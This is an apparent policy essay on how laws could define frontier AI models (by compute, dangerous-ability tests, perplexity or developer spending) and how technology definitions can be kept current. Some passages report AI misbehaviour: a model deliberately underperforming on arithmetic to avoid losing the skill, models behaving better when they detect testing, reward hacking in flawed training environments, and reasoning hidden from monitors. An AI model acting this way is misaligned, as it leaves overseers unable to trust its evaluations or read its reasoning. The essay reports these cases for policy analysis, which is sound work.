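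*The Closing Window* states that training thresholds can work on their own only if advanced models still need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Some proposed international agreements rely on both assumptions more heavily than any current law does, because they would prohibit training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four such proposals, whose limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. One of them adds a separate limit of 10^23 on training after the original run. The limits differ by a factor of a thousand partly because people disagree about how much risk to accept, and partly because compute alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

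## "Frontier model" defined by ability, test score or developer

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York will do the same from January, so several of the most capable models on sale are probably not frontier models in either state. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

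A lower number would cover those models for a while. Lawmakers could also stop counting operations and define the most capable models by what they can do, by a general test score, or by the company that makes them.

### Naming the dangerous task

An ability-based definition covers a model if it can do a named dangerous task, such as "give a person without scientific training the help needed to make a biological weapon". President Biden's 2023 order began with such a definition but then relied on compute instead. The great advantage of defining models by ability is that the definition refers to the danger itself. A developer can't avoid it by training more efficiently or by distilling a small model from a large one, because coverage still depends on whether the resulting model can do the task.

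Under a definition based on ability, someone must still test which models qualify. Evaluators can't let a volunteer build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, or trials in which novices attempt harmless procedures with and without the model. The definition therefore still depends on a proxy, though a much closer one than compute. It should also state how hard evaluators must try to get a model to succeed, because a model may fail when it answers at once and succeed after reasoning for a hundred thousand tokens. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, suggested in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

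A test also stops showing how good the best models are once they get nearly everything right, at which point it is saturated. One benchmark requires a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. According to a text that the Chinese site 53AI reposted, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. METR's best-known test estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, METR could say only that the figure was "at least" 16 hours.

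That result would be enough to show whether Mythos Preview fell under a law covering models that can do ten hours' work. If the law set the line at 40 hours, nobody could tell which side the model was on without new tasks, which are expensive to make. Timing five skilled people on a single 40-hour task takes 200 hours of paid work, and a useful test needs many tasks.

Saturation does less harm when the law is aimed at a fixed danger. If every new model passes the weapons test, the definition covers every new model, which is arguably right because they all pose that danger. But the test would then be a poor way to identify the few most capable models.

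A harder problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory conditions and cut emissions only there. An AI model may behave similarly without anyone at the company intending it. In a 2024 experiment by the safety organisation Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead engineers to remove the skill. An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic. A regulator could require developers to train a copy of the model specifically to do well on the test, which makes deliberate failure harder. This costs more, and the regulator would have to trust the people doing the training or send its own staff.

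Even with good evidence, two careful readers can disagree about whether a company has crossed an ability threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for stronger safeguards, including one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its models' abilities are advancing, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution plausibly explains the change. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the policy and a METR investigation that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and had seen only the public version. If a statute used this test, the company's duties would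 depend on whose reading prevailed, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

### Perplexity

With a general test score, lawmakers do not have to name each danger in advance. The leading candidate in late 2026 was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning.

For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator looks up the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

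loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is 0.73 and the perplexity is 2.07, so the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of 2.01, and a loss of 0.60 gives 1.82. Researchers usually quote the loss, which OpenAI calls "log-perplexity". Lower is better for both.

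A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI uses its own computer code, and Anthropic uses its own data. The scores of 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 therefore don't show that Claude predicts text three times as well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

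A regulator could make every company test its models on the same text, but a model best predicts the kind of text it trained on. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they could not compare the models by their loss on a fixed text, so they used question-answering tests instead. Better data had cut the compute needed for a given ability 12-fold, and better models had cut it 3.7-fold. A standard text would therefore distort comparisons between companies that trained on different data, and on this small-scale evidence, data is where companies had improved most.

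The figure also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a text of 4,000 characters add up to 700. If the tokenizer produces 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.70. If another tokenizer produces 1,250 tokens and the total stays at 700, the average is 0.56, though the model is no better at predicting the text. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, made this one of the main objections to using the measure as a limit. This problem is the easier one to fix, because a regulator could divide the total by the number of characters, which gives 0.175 in both cases.

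### "Common limits"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

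The argument for perplexity is fairly strong. It summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate the way question sets do, and can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects efficiency improvements that a count of training compute doesn't, since a well-designed model trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations still has a low loss. Models that behave differently under testing are probably less of a worry, because perplexity measures raw prediction.

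Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analyzed the 13 models in OpenAI's data. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A company with a model at 0.76 would have taken more than two and a half years to reach 0.70 at the old pace, but would take less than five months at the new one. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had reached 0.732, so a limit of 0.70 that looked distant in 2025 could apply to it or its successor early in 2027.

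The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that the test text was small and that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

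*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a broader proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made on November 30. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure, and would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. A legislature could also use the same measure to define a frontier model, for example as any model with a loss below 0.75.

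### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Kaplan's first objection was that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. To show this, Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. The index combines many benchmarks using a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The figures for four OpenAI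 models follow.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart.

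The gap has probably widened as companies have shifted more of their training to reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pre-training on balance. Beam, for example, was pre-trained on 6,144 chips for less than four weeks, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. A score taken after pre-training would not have reflected the reinforcement learning, which used at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

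The opposite mismatch also occurred in 2026, when loss fell much faster but the general ability index did not speed up to the same degree. In its December note about extra tokens, METR offered a hypothesis to explain this. Whatever the reason, a legislature could not assume that a 0.05 fall in loss would bring the same increase in ability next year as it did last year.

Kaplan's second objection was that companies could game the test by making their models look worse at prediction to avoid the limit. Towards the end of pre-training, developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text differ from its training data. Any of these would raise the published loss with little effect on the finished model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't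 choose models by their loss, so they wouldn't complain. To look worse on the ability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor would be more likely to catch a lie than a change in training.

This argument works well for products but less well for models that a company keeps for itself, because a company loses no customers by testing an internal model with poor tools and a small budget. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 scored 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

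Kaplan also argued that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for a model to practise on, and a badly designed reward can teach the model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). In automated audits of four Claude models given the same later training, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pre-training.

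That evidence is thin. The four models come from one company, and Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pre-training lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepted that this happens but thought the monitors would improve too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlighted another of Kaplan's points, that companies could use the time while the limit holds to find better ways to train.

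A cap on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that among models whose parameters anyone can download, those at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the leading ones (plausible range 35% to 75%). If this held for the closed companies, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace. Models just outside a legal definition based on perplexity would therefore keep getting more capable every year.

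### Regulating the company

A developer-based definition covers companies rather than models. California already uses one for its heaviest duties, which apply only to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a poor proxy for research. The start-up Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars from investors in 2024 and 2025 without a product to sell.

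Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed a better developer-based definition in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in 2025. The law would apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. They argued that much of the risk comes from what a company does, such as how it guards its models against theft and uses them internally before release, rather than from the features of any one model. Financial regulators supervise large banks similarly, without deciding afresh whether each loan is dangerous. Start-ups and universities would be exempt even if they trained a large model.

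The events of 2026 strengthened this argument. Kaplan thought a company might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, but still described compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company's total spending includes all of this compute, whereas the cost of a single run can be very misleading. When DeepSeek published a figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model, it noted that this left out earlier research and experiments.

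The usual objection to a spending threshold is that danger doesn't always come from companies that spend a lot. A small company can distil a capable model from someone else's, or download one and remove its refusals. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in the same month as Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, advised against thresholds based on generic features of a developer. Its reasoning fits headcount and revenue better than research spending, but a threshold based on any of the three could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

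Research spending is also easier to check than a model's compute, at least for companies with audited accounts, though a company could still lower its reported spending by moving researchers to a sister company or renting chips from its parent at an artificially low price. American regulators faced the same tactic in futures trading and proposed counting all companies under common control together. A spending test would also cover a carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software, which would then have to write a safety plan for risks its software can't pose, unless the law specified what kind of AI research counts.

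### Five hard cases

The table applies four invented definitions to the same cases. The first covers a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the second a model that passes a test of its ability to help make weapons, the third a model whose loss is below 0.75 on a standard text, and the fourth a model whose developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In every case except the weather model, the finished product is assumed to be actually able to help someone make a weapon.

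| Case | Compute | Ability | Perplexity | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small company's model, distilled from a leading one | Missed | Covered, if someone tests it | Probably missed | Missed |
| A large company's modest model after heavy reinforcement learning, 7 × 10^25 operations in all | Missed | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| A start-up's team of agents, built on a model that can't do the task alone | Missed | Missed, if the law tests only models | Missed | Missed |
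| A large company's weather model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered, because it doesn't predict text | Covered, with everything else the company does |
| A large company's strong model, used only internally, 8 × 10^25 operations | Missed | Covered, if outsiders can test it | Covered, if the company reports its loss | Covered |

A compute threshold misclassifies the model in every row, partly because these are hard cases. It would still cover an ordinary giant language model, and it would cover the internal model if training had taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations. California's definition avoids the error about the weather model because it covers only foundation models. It is less clear whether a costly video model is a foundation model, since it can make many kinds of film but do little else.

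Perplexity is better than compute at identifying an efficiently trained model, such as the one in the last row, but equally bad at detecting abilities that a model gains after pre-training. It doesn't cover the team of agents, since running many copies together doesn't change the underlying model. The other definitions don't cover it either, unless the ability test applies to whole systems.

The ability test makes the fewest mistakes in theory, but most of its correct answers depend on someone honestly evaluating a model that performs at its full ability. For the internal model, the evaluator would need access inside the company. The developer test avoids this problem because the law applies before anyone knows what the company has built, but it misses small firms and includes harmless work at large ones.

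### Combining the tests

A law that applies to any model meeting at least one of several tests misses fewer dangerous models but covers more models overall. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their mistakes were unrelated, a law that covered models meeting either test would miss only 4%. But in the table, compute and perplexity both miss the distilled model, the model with heavy reinforcement learning and the agents, so adding perplexity to compute catches only one more row, the last. Adding the developer test to compute catches two more rows, and adding the ability test catches three. Combining tests that fail for different reasons is more useful than adding a second measure of training.

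A law that requires a model to meet every test has the opposite effect. California's heaviest duties require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, which keeps them off nearly everyone who doesn't need them. But a developer can also avoid them by failing either test. None of the five rows in the table would fall under those duties. The weather model would on the number alone, but California's foundation-model condition excludes it.

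Kaplan proposed that companies combine several measures in setting their own limits. They would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised. A company might also wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research, to give the evaluators time to test it.

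A statute could first use research spending to determine which companies the regulator watches, then use ability tests to determine which of their models, released or internal, need strong safeguards. Ability tests are expensive, and with this order only a few companies would have to pay for them. The maker of the weather model would pay little, because a brief check would show that the model can't answer questions about weapons.

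A mixed definition is more complex, because each test adds a number or a judgment that companies can dispute and that can go out of date separately. A start-up's lawyer can check one compute figure in an afternoon, but applying a mixed definition might take an outside laboratory weeks. The spending filter would also leave the small company's distilled model and the start-up's agents outside the law. To cover them, officials would need the power to designate a dangerous product regardless of who made it, as the European Commission can for general-purpose models, and a way to find out about such products.

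## Broad wording and regular updating

Lawmakers can try to keep a legal definition of a kind of software accurate in two ways. They can word it broadly enough to cover new products, or they can arrange for someone to revise it regularly.

### The case for neutral wording

The argument for technology-neutral wording assumes that drafters can't foresee which techniques engineers will invent, and that the harm software does depends on its function. A rejected loan applicant, for example, is no better off if a points scale made the decision instead of a neural network. If both assumptions are true, a definition based on function should keep covering harmful programs, while one based on technique will miss new ones. The EU seemed to accept this argument when it dropped the list of techniques from its draft AI Act.

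The meaning of "neutral" is less clear. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that supporters used the term in different senses, and asked whether neutrality was as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". The legal scholar Brad Greenberg complained in 2016 that people often invoke the principle but seldom examine it.

Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, showed how much the meaning given to "neutrality" matters in Canadian copyright law. On a restrictive reading, neutrality means that the same words apply to every medium. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada accordingly held that the incidental copies broadcasters make while preparing a programme are copies like any others, even if digital equipment makes them necessary. On a functional reading, neutrality means that old and new technologies should end up in the same position. In 2012 the court had refused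 to add up all the song previews streamed by an online shop's customers, because the large total would have put digital shops at a disadvantage. Craig preferred to ask what copyright is for and adjust the rights to suit that purpose, and doubted that any law could be truly neutral.

For a drafter, the most relevant meaning of technology neutrality is wording that lasts. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, described a trade-off between making legislation abstract enough to survive new technology and concrete enough that people know what it requires. In Koops's account, the right balance depends on how fast the technology changes and how urgently people need certainty.

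### Functions are hard to foresee too

The first premise is true, but it also applies to functions. Bennett Moses gave the example of a rule that every new car must have anti-lock brakes. A better rule would set a stopping distance and leave the choice of brakes to the manufacturer. But if someone invented a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, that rule would ban it for no good reason. The drafter could instead prohibit harmful collisions, but that rule might miss vehicles that fly. The only wording sure to cover every future invention is something like "all must act so as to preserve human life", which gives a car company almost no guidance.

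She advised writing at the most general level at which the rule still works in practice. Even that cannot prevent every surprise, because ordinary words may rely on facts that later change. Until in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so nobody drafting a custody law in 1800 had a reason to specify which of the two "mother" meant. The word "decision" in European data protection law had a similar weakness, because the drafters pictured one body that both assessed a person and decided.

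Abstract wording also creates uncertainty as soon as a rule takes effect. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that a company can easily follow a rule to install a particular component, but may have to guess which equipment will meet a performance standard. Small companies find this hardest. Some regulations therefore give examples of technologies that comply but also allow others.

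### When the method matters

The second premise, that harm depends on function, holds for a refused loan but not for every kind of harm. The 1991 American law on automated calls also restricts unsolicited faxes, and it defines a fax machine as equipment that can turn paper into a signal for a telephone line or turn such a signal back into paper. An advertisement has the same function whether it arrives by fax or e-mail, but the fax uses the recipient's paper and ink. Bennett Moses thought such differences in cost could justify stricter rules for faxes. Many people now receive faxes as e-mail attachments, which use no paper or ink unless the recipient prints them.

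The method can matter for AI as well. A program that applies a typed-in table of benefit rates may contain mistakes, but an inspector can read the table. A trained model may have tendencies that nobody chose and appear only in testing. A duty to look for such tendencies makes sense for the model but would be mostly useless for the table-based program, even if both calculate the same benefit.

Even where function is the right test, judges may disagree about what the function is. The American Copyright Act of 1976 covers performances transmitted to the public by "any device or process", wording that names no particular technology. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers, designed its system around this definition. It assigned each viewer a separate tiny antenna and a separate recording, and argued that it was making thousands of private transmissions. A federal appeals court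 agreed. Greenberg calls this view of the system, from inside the machine, the "internal perspective". In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo because it operated much like a cable company.

### Laws that ought to run out

People who favor broad wording assume that a law should keep covering new technology. Paul Ohm, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department, disputed this in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He argued that some surveillance laws should name a technology so that they lose their force as people stop using it. The police would then have to ask Congress for power over whatever replaced it, and Congress would have to debate the matter again.

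In 1986 Congress defined a pen register as a device that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone line. That definition fitted the Internet badly, and in October 2001 Congress widened it to cover "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The old wording did force Congress to revisit the question, but Congress did so in the weeks after the September 11 attacks, when there was little time for debate.

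Broad wording has not kept the rest of that 1986 law current. According to Brookings' *It’s time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), the law's drafters meant it to accommodate new technology, but parts of it are decades out of date. One provision let the government read e-mails more than 180 days old without a warrant. It was written when few people left messages on a server that long. A reform proposal published by Lawfare, a website on national security law, would make the framework more technology-neutral by extending the protections for telephone calls to electronic communications.

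Ohm's argument conflicts less with this proposal than their labels suggest. Neutral wording extends whatever a law contains to new technology, so it is more attractive for a protection than for a power. It also matters who benefits when a definition stops working. Police who lose a power because a surveillance law is obsolete have every reason to tell Congress, but when a safety law becomes obsolete, the companies it covered lose a duty and the people it protected may not notice.

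### Precise rules and vague standards

Breadth and precision are separate choices. "Any computer" is broad and fairly precise, while "a dangerous trading program" is narrow and vague. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), compared ways of deciding when an airline pilot must retire. Since 1959, American regulators had barred anyone from flying commercially after turning 60. A regulator could instead ban any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish long tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours.

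Diver judged rules by three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words the same way, accessible if people can apply it easily, and congruent if it produces the results its author wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible but grounds many safe pilots. "Unreasonable risk" may be congruent, but two doctors could apply it differently. The tables might be transparent and congruent, but they would take a lot of work to use. Exempting fit sixty-year-olds would require a definition of "fit", and Diver doubted the value of a test such as pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes. Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007, 48 years after the original rule.

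Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains when a precise law is worth the extra effort of writing it. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, the government decides what the law requires before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a judge decides afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so rules tend to be better for conduct that happens often.

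Suppose an agency spends $2 million to write a precise definition of a kind of software, or $200,000 to write a vague one. Each company then pays a lawyer $1,000 to find out whether the precise definition covers its product, or $10,000 to find out whether the vague one does. The precise definition costs $1.8 million more to write and saves $9,000 per product, so it pays for itself after 200 products. With 50 new products a year, that takes four years. If technology makes the definition useless after two, the vague one would have been cheaper. With 500 products a year, the precise definition pays for itself in about five months, and rewriting it every year would still save money overall. These figures leave out the cost of wrong results, which may be much larger than the lawyers' fees.

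This reasoning favours precise rules for hiring tools and loan software, which thousands of companies use. Leading AI models differ because few companies make them and the technology changes quickly, so officials could judge each model individually. Diver also warned that simple rules work badly for relative questions, such as which of several applicants most deserves a licence, and "the most capable models" is a relative category. The main argument for precise rules even here is that a developer wants to know its duties before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and uncertainty is expensive for that developer even if few others need an answer.

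### Changing the threshold

A law can combine broad wording with regular updating by having the legislature set a general aim and an agency set the numbers. Diver's account suggests that this division is common because precise wording gets harder to negotiate as more people have to agree on it, so large bodies tend to prefer vague formulas. An agency with technical staff can amend a number faster than a legislature. Bennett Moses recommended this division for the same reason. Salvador argues that obsolescence is an ordinary part of how law develops and does damage mainly when institutions are too rigid to respond.

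The AI Act gives the European Commission this job for models with systemic risk. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the training-compute threshold by delegated act, a binding rule that needs no new statute. The European Parliament or the national governments can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 40% if a change took six months, so the procedure is probably fast enough.

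Deciding which way to move the threshold is harder. The Commission must act when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and the article lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons. Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so the Commission would have to decide whether the threshold should identify the newest models or the dangerous ones. The Act also lets the Commission supplement the threshold with other benchmarks and indicators, which may be the better option.

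California's SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. In Diver's terms, these criteria concern transparency and accessibility. The department must also assess new evidence relevant to the law's purposes, a more general instruction that covers congruence. The legislature can ignore the recommendations. A review can also end with no change, as when ESMA kept its thresholds for high-frequency trading. Congress has sometimes slowed updates, as it did with the computer speeds at which exporters had to notify the government.

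### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces a decision by ending a law unless the legislature renews it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the American government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with help from American companies, has had one since Congress enacted it in 2008. The first was in 2012 and the next at the end of 2017. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2017) argued that any statute should expire if predictable changes in technology threaten to make it obsolete.

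Congress revised the definition in the 2024 renewal, after the secret court that supervises the programme ruled that a company was not an "electronic communication service provider" and did not have to help. Congress extended the term to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but excluded hotels, restaurants and private homes, among others. Critics said the new wording could reach almost any business with a wireless router. The renewal deadline led Congress to revise the definition within about a year of the final ruling, but lawmakers were short of time and made it very broad.

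That renewal lasted only two years. In 2026 members of both parties blocked several extensions that lacked privacy reforms, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that wants such reforms. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law urged Congress to make the programme permanent before it lapsed that April, arguing that a gap would help terrorists and hostile hackers.

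Expiry dates give bargaining power to whoever would be content to see the law end. For surveillance laws, those are mostly people worried about privacy. For an AI safety law that expired every three years, they would be the companies it regulates, which could gain more by blocking renewal than by arguing over definitions. A legislature could avoid this by letting only the law's numerical threshold expire. For example, a stricter threshold could take effect if nobody set a new one within three years, which would give the companies a reason to ask for the review.

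### Anti-evasion clauses

An anti-evasion clause extends a definition to things designed to escape it. When Congress regulated swaps (contracts that exchange one stream of payments for another) after the 2008 financial crisis, it told the CFTC to include transactions "structured to evade" the law in the definition. Under the resulting rule, the label on a contract doesn't settle whether it is a swap. The CFTC does not treat a structure as evasion merely because it avoids the rules, and considers whether the structure has a legitimate business purpose.

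That question is difficult for software because evasion and compliance can look alike. If a chipmaker designs a slower chip to stay under an export limit, it has arguably complied with the limit. If a developer cuts its training run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25, the model may be less capable, or it may be equally capable because the developer trained it more efficiently and would have done so anyway. A regulator can rarely prove which motive mattered most.

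Clauses that don't depend on motive are easier to apply. Examples include the CFTC's proposal to add together the trading of companies under common control and the Commerce Department's method of counting linked data centres as one. These clauses work against splitting, but they don't cover a new product that fits just under the limit. To cover it, officials need the power to name a product that poses the risk, whatever its measurements. Such powers are vague, and Bennett Moses noted that vague terms can stop people from calibrating their conduct to the very edge of the law. But the vagueness also worries companies that have no wish to go near that edge.

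### Judges and reinterpretation

American agencies also used to be able to update a law by reinterpreting its words. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if the agency had previously read it differently. In 2007, Bennett Moses relied on this doctrine as the quickest way to settle how old words apply to new technology.

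The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when the legislature enacted it, and that judges must find it for themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it, so a new reading of an old word carries less weight. Justice Kagan, in dissent, listed the rules on AI among the questions that judges would now decide in place of experts.

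*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) concerned the definition of a fax machine. A medical practice sued over unsolicited faxes on behalf of everyone who had received them, including people who used online fax services. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine", and the trial judge felt bound by that ruling and rejected the online claims. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that trial judges must interpret the statute themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. It did not decide whether the definition covers online fax services. A company that follows an FCC ruling may therefore still lose in court, and judges may disagree about the same definition for years.

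Under the two rulings, a court can still apply a definition's fixed meaning to new devices, as Judge Easterbrook did when he held that an emergency radio system was a computer. Congress can also expressly authorise an agency to define a particular term, as *Loper Bright* accepts, and in June 2025 the Court rejected a challenge to another broad grant of power to the FCC. A law that covers "frontier models, as the Secretary defines them by rule" would therefore be much safer than one that leaves the term vague and depends on a helpful interpretation.

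Courts could do more of the updating. Bennett Moses favoured judges reading statutes in light of their purpose, which is roughly how the Court of Justice reached its result in *SCHUFA*. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi went further, proposing that judges be able to revise obsolete statutes the way they revise their own precedents. American courts never fully adopted this. Bennett Moses thought it would solve few problems, because setting aside a redundant law does not create the new law that is needed.

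### Seventeen definitions

The table gives the first major official act that changed or settled what each text covered. It leaves out changes to the surrounding rules, such as the 1990s amendments in which Congress dropped the federal-interest limit on computer crimes.

| Term | Year of text | Who first changed its reach | How | Effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Computer" (US) | 1984 | Federal appeals court | Ruling, 2005 | Wider | 21 |
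| Autodialer (US) | 1991 | FCC | Order, 2003 | Wider | 12 |
| "Artificial or prerecorded voice" (US) | 1991 | FCC | Decision on soundboards, 2020 | Wider | 29 |
| Export limit in MTOPS (US) | 1992 | Commerce Department | New number, 1994 | Narrower | 2 |
| "Solely" automated decision (1995 Directive) | 1995 | German Federal Court of Justice | Ruling, 2014 | Narrower | 19 |
| "Electronic agent" (UETA) | 1999 | Nobody | | | 27 so far |
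| "Algorithmic trading" (EU) | 2014 | European Commission | Delegated regulation, 2016 | Wider | 2 |
| "Solely" automated decision (GDPR) | 2016 | Data protection regulators | Guidelines, 2018 | Wider | 2 |
| High message rate (EU) | 2016 | Nobody | | | 10 so far |
| Automated employment decision tool (New York City) | 2021 | City agency | Rule, 2023 | Narrower | 2 |
| Automated system for sales calls (Florida) | 2021 | Legislature | Amendment, 2023 | Narrower | 2 |
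| AI chip limit (US) | 2022 | Commerce Department | New rule, 2023 | Wider | 1 |
| High-risk AI system (Colorado) | 2024 | Legislature | Replacement law, 2026 | Narrower | 2 |
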